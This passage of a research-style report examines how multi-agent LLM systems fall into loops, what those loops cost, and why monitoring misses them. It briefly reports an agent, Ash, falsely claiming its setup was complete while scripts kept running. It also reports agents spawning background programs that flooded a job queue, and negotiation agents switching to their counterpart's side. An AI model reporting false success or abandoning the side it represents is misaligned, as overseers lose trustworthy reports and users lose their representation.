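Ko and Geiping looked for similar patterns in other companies' models. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics between copies of one model and between different models. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, subtracted the average for the topic, and compared where the conversations ended. Conversations between copies of the same model tended to end in a region specific to that model. The regions also appeared when the researchers removed the debating roles, and repeated runs of selected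 models ended in similar places.

The main measure of separation between these regions is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the squared spread of one model's end points, and the paper treats any value above 1 as evidence of separation. But that distance already includes the spread of both models, so no model could score below 1, and two models whose end points had the same centre and spread would score 2. The actual scores run from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, so on this measure alone only some of the models are clearly separate.

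The differences in behaviour are more convincing. A separate model scored each message for traits such as flattery, agreement and comments on the conversation itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.331 on the last of these, almost three times as much as the next model. Anthropic's tests found the same tendency using different prompts and a different method. In those tests, copies of Haiku 4.5 made the conversation their main topic in 50% of cases. This is probably the best-confirmed detail in this line of research, since two independent teams found it.

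When different models debated each other, they usually moved closer together. Their final messages were on average 23.6% closer than those from the same models' conversations with themselves. The figure was 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly further apart. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way towards its partner's usual end point, but Claude Haiku moved only about 27%. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment on the conversation more often. A developer who has tested a model only with copies of itself therefore can't assume it will behave the same way with another company's agent.

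### Texts that go back and forth

In a simpler experiment, Wang and colleagues asked a model to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Each version tended to resemble the one two steps earlier, so the text alternated between two forms rather than wandering as they had expected. In one example, a "safeguard" against a majority became a "protection" and then a "safeguard" again.

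They measured this with a score that compares each version T(i) with the version two steps before it:

τ = 1 − average of d(T(i), T(i−2))

Here d is the share of the text that has to change to turn one version into the other. A score of 1 means that the text repeats exactly every second round. GPT-4o scored 0.81 on English sentences, while Llama 3 70B had a comparatively weak cycle and scored 0.60. With a prompt that demanded more varied grammar, GPT-4o mini scored 0.67, so versions two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average. A direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68, about twice as much.

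The cycle persisted through most of the researchers' attempts to break it, including choosing at random among four prompts, raising the randomness of the output and replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round. It also persisted when they alternated between four models from three companies, the variant closest to several agents editing one document. Polishing a text and translating it back and forth produced similar cycles, with scores of 0.86 and 0.87. Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to the reversibility of these tasks. A paraphrase can always be paraphrased back into the original, just as the shop's analyst could always delete the two sentences it had added.

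In one variation, the model could also see the previous version and had to produce something different from both that and the current one. The text settled into a cycle of three versions, so the extra memory made the loop longer but did not end it. An agent with a shortened history, which can see only its last few versions, might well return to the one just before them, although the experiment didn't test longer memories.

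The scores may be somewhat higher than an ordinary agent would produce. In each round the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the one the model rated most probable, which favours familiar wording. When they picked a candidate at random instead, the cycle weakened. The models are also from 2024 or earlier. Ko and Geiping describe a 2026 study by Tacheny that extended the work to prompts asking for the opposite of a text, and found that the wording of the prompt strongly affected whether the texts converged or kept changing in new ways. Some pairs of agents may therefore not fall into the exact two-step cycle.

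The experiment also didn't test whether the model would stop, since the model had no way to refuse a sixteenth round or report that the sentence was already fine.

### Conversations that the agents can end

In one version of its tests, Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 end their conversation at any time, and they did so after about seven turns. They still converged on discussing consciousness and thanking each other profusely, but they typically reached a natural conclusion before the spiritual themes, emojis and silences began. This suggests that much of the strange behaviour in the 30-turn conversations came from making the models continue after they had finished.

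This result is the most direct evidence on stopping in any of these experiments, but it is limited. Anthropic gives only an approximate average, which could hide a few very long conversations. Its later tests on newer models connected each pair for 30 turns, so they did not repeat the result. The copies also had no task, so neither had an unanswered question or an unfixed fault to keep it going.

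In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce studied how often an agent abandoned its role and took on its partner's, which they call echoing. They ran more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between a customer agent and a seller agent negotiating over a car, a hotel room or supplies. Each agent had private goals and a tool for ending the conversation, and the program stopped them once each had responded at least twelve times. In one conversation, a customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, and the hotel's agent accepted it.

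Echoing occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations, even with instructions to represent only the customer's interests, and GPT-5 in 2–10%. Models that reasoned before answering echoed slightly less often than those that didn't (32.8% against 37.7% on average), and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. A language model was used to label the conversations that contained echoing, and its labels matched those of human reviewers in 91.1% of a sample of 150.

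Other researchers have also seen agents lose their roles. According to Ko and Geiping, CAMEL's developers had already reported agents that swapped roles, and a 2024 study found that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself. The basic finding therefore has some independent support, but the percentages come from a single team and mostly from negotiations. The same team found much less echoing in simulated medical consultations.

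There is little sign that echoing caused loops, even though two agents that both act as the seller have no buyer. Of all the conversations, 93.2% ended in a completed transaction. Those with echoing lasted only slightly longer on average, 9.6 turns against 8.7, and that difference may not be an effect of echoing, since a longer conversation gives an agent more chances to lose its role.

The study doesn't rule out a link between echoing and loops, however. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in conversations that ended successfully. They left out the other 6.8%, which would include any exchange that looped until it reached the twelve-turn limit without a deal. Echoing also usually starts shortly before that limit, so the study couldn't show whether a conversation would have gone on for hundreds of turns.

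The researchers reduced echoing to about 9% by making each agent state its role in a separate field of every reply. They tested this only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, not on the Gemini models, one of which had the highest rate, so comparing the 9% with the overall averages overstates the improvement. The format keeps agents in their roles but doesn't make them stop replying. MARG's leader and workers could have stated their roles correctly every time and still gone on thanking each other.

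## When does a loop grow instead of merely repeating?

A loop grows when each pass multiplies some quantity, such as a price or the number of messages, by more than 1 on average. This factor is the loop's gain. With a gain of 1 the loop repeats at the same level, and with a gain below 1 it dies down. One loop can have different gains for different quantities, such as the number of messages and their cost.

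### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

The clearest documented case of a gain above 1 involves two simple pricing programs and no language model. In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic on how flies develop. Amazon listed two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rules behind them.

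Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full pass therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

so they rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen's guess is that bordeebook didn't own the book and charged enough to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered one.

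Eisen's figures agree closely. On the second day, he saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57. Eight more passes multiply that by 1.268429⁸, or about 6.70, which gives a price within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak on 18 April. This arithmetic is a better check than The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), which gives the same peak and rounded versions of the two multipliers but relies on Eisen.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again about 1.27 times as much. Somebody had corrected the price, but bordeebook's rule had not changed. If profnath had also gone back to its old rule, the price would have passed $23 million again in about seven weeks.

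Any markup above about 0.17% on bordeebook's side would have made the prices rise without end, because the loop grows when bordeebook's multiplier exceeds 1/0.9983, or about 1.0017. With a markup of 0.1%, the gain would have been 0.9993, and the prices would have fallen slowly until one seller reached its minimum.

Prices settle at a definite level above zero if the gain is below 1 and one rule also adds a fixed amount. Suppose bordeebook had charged $10 plus 0.9 times profnath's price. If B is bordeebook's price on one day, its price on the next is

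10 + 0.9 × 0.9983 × B ≈ 10 + 0.8985 × B

The price stops changing when B = 10/(1 − 0.8985), or about $98. Even starting from $23 million, it would come within a dollar of $98 after a little over five months, because each pass would remove about a tenth of the remaining gap.

### Messages that trigger more messages

For messages, the gain is the average number of new messages that each message triggers, usually written R. One message leads to an average of R messages on the next pass, R² on the pass after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total is

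1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

This gives 2 messages for R = 0.5, 10 for R = 0.9 and 100 for R = 0.99. The earlier example with a constant 0.05 probability of stopping has R = 0.95, which gives the same average of 20 messages.

When two agents swap one message at a time, R can't exceed 1 because no message triggers more than one reply, so the exchange can continue but not grow. In a group chat, one message can trigger several replies. If the chat has N agents and each answers any message from another with probability p, then R = p × (N − 1). With p = 0.2, a message and all the replies that follow from it total 2.5 messages on average in a chat of four agents, and 5 in a chat of five. R reaches 1 with six agents and 2 with eleven. Adding members can therefore make a chat explosive even if every agent behaves exactly as before.

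Real chats depart from this formula. Some programs give an agent all its waiting messages in one call, so six agents post at most six messages per round. The number per round then stops growing, but the exchange can still continue at that level.

The probability of a reply also depends on the message and on what the other agents do. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates social networks in which each agent sees how many of the accounts it follows have shared a post, then decides whether to share it too. How far a post spread depended on both the post and the network. Measurements of a single agent were enough to predict whether a post would spread, but only if they recorded how the agent responded as the number of accounts sharing the post varied. So a developer may be able to estimate R without running the full system, but the tests would have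 to include information about what other agents are doing. Replying is also more complicated than sharing, because an agent can answer the same partner repeatedly.

An R above 1 doesn't make every exchange explode. Suppose each message triggers two new ones with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4, so that R = 1.2. If q is the probability that the exchange dies out, then

q = 0.4 + 0.6 × q²

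The smaller solution, q = 2/3, is the relevant one, so two out of three exchanges end by themselves, most of them quickly. A developer who tried this system three times would have a 30% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

### Agents that start further agents

The same mathematics applies when agents create helper agents. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes agents that work in a sandbox, where outside controls prevent them from causing a specified harm, from agents with the authority to take irreversible actions. If each agent with authority starts m sandboxed helpers on average, and each helper receives authority with probability s, then R for authority is m × s. Five helpers with a one-in-ten chance each give R = 0.5. On average, only two agents then ever hold authority, including the first, though the sandboxed helpers still cost money.

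Wang's model also shows how sharply the risk of catastrophe rises when R exceeds 1. Suppose each agent with authority has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and passes authority to either two agents or none. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% when R = 0.9 and about 4.5% when R = 1. At R = 1.2 it is at least a third, because a third of the trees never die out and a tree that grows forever eventually contains a catastrophe. Making each agent ten times safer would barely change the figure for R = 1.2.

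The average tree size can be misleading even when R is below 1. When R = 0.9 in the same example, the average tree has ten agents, but 55% of trees contain only the first agent, and the standard deviation is about 31 agents. A few very large trees account for much of the total, so the owner can learn little about the worst bill from the average one. Wang's results come from theory and synthetic simulations and include no estimate of R for any real system.

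In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) ran groups of 8 to 512 language-model agents on expanded versions of standard benchmark tasks and traced how one agent's claim led to further delegation, revision and disagreement. Across more than 1.5 million such events, the sizes of these cascades followed a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, up to a cutoff. With an exponent of 2.5, cascades above a given size are only about 32 times as common as cascades above ten times that size, so very large cascades are rare but not extraordinary.

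The largest cascades grew with the number of agents, partly because the researchers gave larger groups larger workloads. Agents also created new branches faster than they merged results. The exponents don't show that the groups were close to R = 1, since a simple branching process at R = 1 has an exponent of 1.5. A large cascade may also be useful work.

### Retries

With retries, the gain depends on how many requests are already failing. *The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s* (tianpan.co, 2026), a blog post about rate limits, gives the arithmetic. When most requests fail, a program that retries each failure twice sends three requests for every one it needs. If service A retries its calls to B this way, and B does the same with its calls to C, then C receives nine requests for each original one. Three layers with three retries each would send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

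When 10% of requests fail, allowing two retries per request raises the load by only 11%, so a test on a healthy system would hardly reveal the problem. The extra load arrives when requests are already failing, and can make more of them fail. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes the same kind of feedback between copies of a service. When one copy fails from overload, the others take over its work and become more likely to fail too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that if a program gives up on slow requests too early, a small delay can become a complete outage because every request gets retried.

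Agents can add another layer of retries, because the model may re-request a call that the surrounding program has already tried several times. Another post on tianpan.co (2026) describes an agent that reaches its usage limit, then uses the rest of its allowance on retries and gets no work done.

### What a steady exchange costs

Even a steady exchange gets more expensive, because every call resends the whole history. If two agents write messages of 500 tokens, the first call sends 500 tokens, the second 1,000 and the 400th 200,000. The total is

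500 × (1 + 2 + … + 400) = 500 × 400 × 401/2 ≈ 40 million input tokens

although the agents have written only 200,000 tokens between them. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the total. At $3 per million input tokens, the 400 calls cost about $120.

If the program then trims the history to keep it at 200,000 tokens, every further call costs $0.60. Two calls a minute make 2,880 a day, or $1,728. At that rate, the loop would take 27 days to run up the $47,000 in the GetOnStack story.

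Anthropic's *Pricing* listed the input prices in the table below in November 2026, and the other columns are calculated from them. Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 to $3 on 1 September but cancelled the increase, so the $3 price now applies only to older Sonnet models.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | One call with 200,000 tokens | The same call from cache | One day at two calls a minute, no cache |
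|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $3.00 | $0.60 | $0.06 | $1,728 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts over 100,000 tokens) | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $288 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.40 | $0.02 | $1,152 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.80 | $0.04 | $2,304 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $1.60 | $0.04 | $4,608 |

Lower prices don't necessarily make a loop cheaper, because most newer models accept up to a million tokens at the standard rate. If the history grew to that length on Sonnet 5.5, each call would cost $2, or $5,760 a day.

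Caching, which applies the lower rate to recently processed text, reduces these figures as long as each call begins with the same text as the last. On Sonnet 5.5, the input for the first 400 calls costs about $80 without caching and about $5 with it. The total still grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

The caching discount can disappear once the history is full. According to Anthropic's guide to caching in Claude Code, the text must match exactly from the beginning, and the provider has to reprocess everything after any change. A program that drops the oldest message before each call changes the text near the beginning, so each call costs the full price for nearly the whole history, or 25% more if the program also stores the new version in the cache. Claude Code avoids this by occasionally replacing a long history with a summary, which also shortens the next calls.

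A loop's cost also depends on its speed. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, stored text expires after five minutes by default, and each use restarts that period at no extra cost, so a fast loop keeps getting the discount. With a history of 200,000 tokens on Sonnet 5.5, a loop that makes a call every six minutes spends about $4 an hour on input. A loop that makes two calls a minute spends about $2.80, despite making twelve times as many calls with a history that keeps growing.

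### Why copies of one model collide

Agents that compete for something scarce can also drive up each other's activity. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

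Anthropic doesn't give the number of agents, the length of the run or the system's capacity. One program sending 30 requests a second would take about 22 hours to reach 2.4 million, and ten programs would take a little over two. The system may have had room for only 117 jobs anyway, in which case the extra requests were wasted but the agents didn't lose any jobs because of them.

An agent competing for limited places has a reason to ask more often. Suppose ten agents send requests at the same rate and the system picks among the requests at random. If one agent doubles its rate, its share of the places rises from 10% to 18%. If all ten double their rates, each agent's share returns to 10%, but the system has twice as many requests to handle and every agent has the same reason to double its rate again.

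Copies of one model often make the same choice in this position, where ten people might try different things. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents came online together to build a game, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents in a writing workshop, given no guidance on the subject, repeatedly chose the same title for their first story. When Anthropic asked a group of agents that could communicate to each create something impressive, over half still built one of the same two kinds of program. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and use different models.

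Two agents that make the same choice keep colliding only if they also react to the collision in the same way. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested this with two copies of a model that had to collect eight balls without communicating. If both picked the same ball, neither got it. With the model's randomness turned off, the agents never completed the task, because they picked the same ball, changed their choice in the same way and collided again. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference, since the labels didn't assign particular balls to either agent.

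Some randomness breaks this pattern. If two agents choose independently among K balls with the same probabilities, they pick different balls at most 1 − 1/K of the time, which is 87.5% with eight balls and 50% with two. They reach that maximum only if every ball is equally likely. Models usually pick some balls more often than others, so two agents pick the same ball more often than these figures imply. Even choosing completely at random, they would need about 5.7 steps on average to collect all eight balls, compared with four if they divided the balls perfectly. Yuan and colleagues also found that randomness made the agents worse at tasks where both had to choose the same target.

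Random delays spread retries out over time. Many programs use exponential backoff, which lengthens the wait after each failure. But if a hundred workers fail together and all wait exactly one second, they also return together. In an example from tianpan.co, the service can accept 60 of them, and the other 40 fail at the same moment and stay synchronised. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) gives the same reason for not relying on backoff alone. If two agents each wait a random time between 0 and 10 seconds, they arrive within 0.2 seconds of each other only about 4% of the time.

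Random timing can also help language-model agents that compete for shared resources. In *DPBench*, five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of runs. When the prompt told them to sometimes wait a turn or two before taking anything, they never deadlocked in 20 runs. One round of messages before each action had almost no effect (86.7% of runs deadlocked), but three rounds also brought the rate down to zero. Having the program pick the delay at random is probably safer than asking the model for a random number, since copies of a model might well favour the same number.

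*The default jitter* summarises an AWS simulation in which clients using randomised exponential backoff sent about a third as many requests as clients that retried immediately, but took about 2.5 times as long to finish. The reduction in requests is usually worth the delay, and Brooker notes in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* that most of AWS's own software libraries now support randomised backoff.

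But delaying requests or messages doesn't change how many new ones each triggers. During a long outage, even well-randomised backoff only postpones the extra load, according to tianpan.co. If the two booksellers had updated their prices at random times of day, the book's price would still have risen 27% with every round of updates.

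## Why does nobody notice for hours or days?

People often fail to notice a loop because the usual monitoring tools measure activity, and looping agents are active. Their calls succeed, their messages arrive and each agent's log looks normal. People usually discover the loop from the bill, but billing data can be a day old.

Some of these causes have better evidence than others. Researchers have measured how hard it is to find a fault in a log, and cloud companies publish the delays in their billing data. The claims about divided responsibility, alerts that don't stop anything and inattentive staff rest mostly on practitioners' accounts, which contain few measurements.

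### What the instruments show

When an ordinary program fails, it usually produces an error that a monitoring tool can count. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently instead, and that the effects of a bad early decision may become visible only many steps later. A loop may not involve a bad decision at all. The table shows what six common instruments record when agents are working and when they are looping.

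| Instrument | Working run | Looping run |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Low | Low, because the looping calls succeed |
| Latency (time per call) | Seconds | Similar, though it may rise as the history grows |
| Throughput (calls per minute) | Steady or busy | Steady or busy |
| Messages sent and received | Rise together, then stop | Rise together and don't stop |
| Tasks marked complete | Rises as agents finish work | Flat, or rises if every step counts as a task |
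| Spending | Grows until the work ends | Keeps growing, often faster |

The differences can be small, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company's agents handle 1,000 customer conversations a day, and each conversation takes ten calls of 10,000 tokens. Input costs the company $200 a day at Claude Sonnet 5.5's price of $2 per million input tokens. Then one conversation gets stuck between two agents that make two calls a minute, each call including a history of 200,000 tokens.

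The stuck conversation adds 2,880 calls a day, an increase of 29%, which could easily pass for a busy day. If 1% of the ordinary calls fail and all the looping ones succeed, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.78%, which looks like an improvement. The median time per call hardly changes because more than three-quarters of the calls are still ordinary. The other 999 conversations finish as usual, and the stuck one probably counts as "in progress" rather than failed.

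Spending changes most, rising to $1,352 a day, nearly seven times the normal amount. But if the provider charges its lower rate for cached (recently processed) text, each looping call costs about 2 cents and the loop adds only $58 a day. Spending then also rises by 29%, which looks like a busy day, so caching makes the loop harder to see in the bill.

Median run lengths can hide stuck runs even when those runs are a large share of the failures. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of agents that use scientific simulation software, reports medians of seven to eight steps per question, which don't show how differently the agents failed. The strongest agents, which used Claude Opus and Sonnet, ran to the 24-step limit in more than 60% of their failures, although they had already settled on an answer. The GPT agents reached the limit in fewer than 10% of their failures, because they tended to commit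 to a wrong answer early.

Of the six instruments, only the count of completed tasks comes close to measuring progress, and how close depends on what counts as a task. A count of customers whose problem is solved stays flat during a loop, but a count of finished steps can rise throughout. Counting steps would have made Mumega's six-hour loop look productive.

### Two healthy dashboards

Agents that belong to different teams can loop without either team seeing anything wrong. tianpan.co's *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug* gives the example of a support agent that is told to pass billing questions to a billing agent, which is told to pass service questions back. A customer complains about a charge for support that never came and asks for access to be restored. The support agent hands the conversation to billing because of the charge, and the billing agent hands it back because of the request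 for access. One team's dashboard counts conversations transferred and the other's counts conversations received, so the two numbers rise together.

Each agent followed its instructions, so each team's log shows only correct decisions. Someone would have to compare the two logs to see the same conversation leave an agent and return within a minute, and neither team has that job.

The program that coordinates the agents may not detect the problem either. tianpan.co's *The Agent That Deadlocked Waiting on Another Agent* argues that most such programs have no way to represent two agents blocking each other. A stuck run stays "in progress" until a time limit expires or a person gets suspicious. The post is mainly about deadlock, but adds that in a livelock every recorded step looks healthy and the bill may be the only symptom.

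All of this is plausible, but the posts include no measurements, and the support and billing agents are an illustration rather than a documented case. *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug* also cites the GetOnStack story in support, but its version says each agent was confident the other should handle the request, which ZenML's summary doesn't mention.

A loop can go unnoticed even when a single group has access to every log, if GetOnStack's and Mumega's accounts are right. One firm ran all of GetOnStack's agents, and one team ran Mumega's, so divided ownership can't be the whole explanation.

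### Unreliable reports of success

A company that asks its agents whether they have finished, instead of reading the logs, may be misled, because agents sometimes wrongly report success. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash said its setup was complete but had left two scripts running with no stopping condition. If the company counts completed tasks from such reports, each false report makes the count wrong.

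Asking a second model to judge the run may not help much. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested this on 660 runs in which an agent served simulated airline or retail customers. The final state of a database determined whether each run had succeeded. The judge, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, called 99% of the runs failures. Most of these verdicts were correct, because 596 runs had failed, but the judge also called nearly all the successful runs failures.

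They then ranked the runs by the probability of failure the judge assigned. The ranking's score is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run ranks above a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The judge scored 0.433, which was not clearly different from guessing. One reason is that successful and failed runs could end with the same polite transfer to a human.

This result comes from one fairly small model with one prompt, but Naagarajan and Streif cite another study in which none of five judges, each tried with five prompting strategies, scored above 0.65 on a related set of tasks. Most of the failures in Naagarajan and Streif's own data involved the agent stopping too early, which is almost the opposite of a loop. The result is therefore good evidence that a fluent final message is a poor guide to whether the task is done, but it doesn't show how well a judge would recognise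 two agents stuck in a loop.

### Finding the fault in a trace

Someone who suspects a problem still has to find it in the trace, which may be too long to read. Two agents that send a total of two 500-token messages a minute produce 1.44 million tokens in a day, about as much text as fourteen novels. A trace that also stores the input to every model call is much longer, because each input repeats the conversation so far.

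Several studies have measured how well language models can diagnose a failed run from its log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have let the run succeed. The annotation took many hours, and the annotators were unsure about some cases. The best accuracy of any automated method tested was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. On the longest logs, accuracy for the step fell to almost zero.

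The 14.2% looks even worse compared with random guessing. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) divides the dataset into 58 logs from a hand-built system and 126 from automatically assembled ones. A random guess finds the right step 4.2% of the time in the first group and 19.1% in the second. In that paper's comparison, the three original methods scored between 15.9% and 17.8% on the second group, slightly worse than guessing.

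Liao and colleagues' own method does considerably better, with 32.76% on the first group and 50.00% on the second. It first reconstructs which earlier steps supplied the information that later steps used, to trace an error back to its origin. It separately searches for loops, defined as repeated rounds that pursue the same unresolved objective without substantive progress. Each search proposes at most two steps, and a model then judges which correction would have made the run succeed.

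The separate search for loops seems to matter. Without it, accuracy on the 126 logs fell from 50% to 33%, although on the other 58 the method got only one fewer right. But removing a search also cuts the maximum number of candidates from four to two, which may explain part of the drop. The improvement over the previous best method is also modest, at 3.45 percentage points on the 58 logs, or two logs.

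A newer model doesn't necessarily improve the diagnosis. Liao and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 found the right step in only about 40% of the 126 logs. The method may suit GPT-4o better, and the comparison doesn't include the strongest models of 2026.

Some of the difficulty comes from missing information. Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not the prompts and context they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers couldn't reliably diagnose at least 21% of its failures from these logs. They built a new set of 220 failures with complete traces. Given these traces and the right answer to the task, a diagnostic method identified the correct agent in 65.9% of cases and the correct step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the system description, it identified the correct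 step in 17%.

The online shop's analyst and checker show why the inputs matter. A log of their messages would contain the checker's repeated objection, but it wouldn't show that the checker never saw earlier versions of the note. An engineer might conclude that the checker had bad instructions, when showing it the previous objections would be a more useful repair.

Results on a larger dataset, Who&When Pro, suggest that failures are harder to diagnose in multi-agent runs than in single-agent ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests only on the dataset's multi-agent runs because existing methods already diagnose nearly all the single-agent failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators produced its 12,326 failures by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. But inserted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones, since each run contains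 a definite mistake at a known place.

A loop may contain no such mistake, as in the shop's exchange. For loops, Liao and colleagues choose the earliest step that starts or sustains the repetition. That is a convention, and another annotator might reasonably choose the first step at which an agent should have given up.

Naagarajan and Streif found that this sort of convention can distort the scores. In their customer-service data, only 66 of the 596 failures contained an action that demonstrably made the goal impossible to reach. For the others, they labelled the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end. A rule that always chose the last step was therefore correct 67% to 96% of the time, depending on the data. It did little better than chance on the failures with a demonstrably decisive action.

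These studies are only indirect evidence about unnoticed loops. Their task is to pinpoint the decisive step in a run already known to have failed, whereas the owner of a looping system must first suspect that something is wrong. Once someone looks, recognising a loop is probably easier than pinpointing its decisive step, because reading a few dozen consecutive messages may be enough to see the repetition.

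### Bills arrive late

Cloud companies' cost data can lag behind a loop's spending by most of a day. AWS updates its budget data up to three times a day, typically 8–12 hours apart, and warns that costs can pass the alert threshold before the customer gets the alert. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that actual costs are typically available within a day but sometimes take more than 24 hours.

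Model providers can report usage much faster. In August 2025, Anthropic stated that usage and cost data typically appeared within five minutes of a completed request. By May 2026, Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* described that service as legacy and directed new customers to another. Even data that arrive this quickly help only if a person looks at them or the customer has set up a program to check them.

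These delays can explain why a loop lasts for hours but not why it lasts for days. A loop as long as Mumega's could start and finish between two updates of AWS's data. The GetOnStack loop's eleven days would have been long enough for 22 to 33 updates at the same rate. If the story is true, delayed data was a small part of the problem.

A company's alert settings can delay detection by days. Suppose the company with 1,000 conversations a day normally spends $6,000 a month, has a monthly budget of $10,000 and asks for a warning at 80%. If the loop starts on the first of the month and costs the full $1,152 a day, spending reaches $8,000 on the sixth day, and the warning may come a day later. If caching reduces the cost of the loop to $58 a day, the company spends about $7,700 in a 30-day month and never gets a warning. AWS also offers alerts based on forecast spending, which would catch the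 expensive loop much sooner but would probably miss the cheap one.

A budget alert also doesn't stop a loop by itself. Google's standard budget option only sends alerts. On 27 July 2026, Google Cloud began previewing budgets that pause a service, for a limited set of services, according to its *Cloud Billing release notes* (2026). AWS notes that costs may keep rising after the customer receives a notification. A loop can run all weekend if the email arrives on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday.

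The software company TinyFish uses the GetOnStack story to make this point. In its version, unlike ZenML's, the team's monitoring showed what was happening, but the team had no automatic way to stop it. That is hard to believe as an explanation for such a long loop, because a team that was watching could have switched off the server, as the owner of Ash and Flux did when he thought they were looping.

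### The error that used to end loops

Larger context windows have removed an accidental safeguard. According to TinyFish, when models could process only about 8,000 tokens, a looping agent soon filled the window, the provider returned an error and the program crashed. Context windows now hold 200,000 tokens and sometimes more than a million.

The table shows how much difference this makes for two agents that write 500-token messages and make two calls a minute. The costs assume $2 per million input tokens and no caching.

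| Context window | Messages before it is full | Time | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 16 | 8 minutes | $0.14 |
| 200,000 tokens | 400 | 3 hours 20 minutes | $80 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 2,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | $2,000 |

The largest context window is 125 times the size of the smallest, but filling it costs nearly 15,000 times as much because every call resends the history. The error may also never occur if the program summarises or trims the history before the window fills.

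TinyFish gives no figures for how many loops the old error stopped, and the error can't have stopped all of them. A program that dropped its oldest messages could keep looping even with a small context window, and a scheduled job could crash and start again the next morning. The mechanism is simple enough to be credible, but its practical importance is unknown.

A long running time has also become a weaker warning sign. When most tasks took minutes, a six-hour run was obviously suspicious, but companies now give agents work that can legitimately take that long. An alarm set at eight hours to avoid interrupting such work would miss a loop as long as Mumega's.

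Measurements of single agents confirm that the link between transcript length and failure varies by task. In Naagarajan and Streif's airline tasks, failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones, and ranking runs by length to identify failures scored 0.740. In the retail tasks, failed runs were slightly shorter and the score was 0.456. A length alarm tuned on the airline tasks would therefore have done slightly worse than chance on the retail tasks.

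Length seems more informative for coding. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to tell failed coding runs from successful ones using the size of each run and how its steps depended on each other. When their statistical model allowed for a curved relationship between size and failure, information about dependencies added nothing to the score. On customer-service tasks it added a little (0.045). None of these experiments specifically tested loops between agents, which could be much longer than normal work or, with a low limit on turns, about the same length.

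### People stop looking

A loop can last for hours simply because nobody is at work. Anthropic's staff found the overnight conversations between their AI shopkeeper and its AI chief executive when they arrived in the morning. A loop that starts at seven on a Friday evening can run for 62 hours before anyone comes in at nine on Monday. At two calls a minute and 40 cents a call, that would cost almost $3,000.

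People may also stop checking a system that seldom fails. An engineer who has read the logs every morning for a year and found nothing has good reason to use the time for something else. Psychologists call this complacency and have seen it with other kinds of automation. It is probably a cause here too, but the studies of agents' failures examined models and logs, not the people who were supposed to watch them. False alarms presumably make complacency worse, since people learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong.

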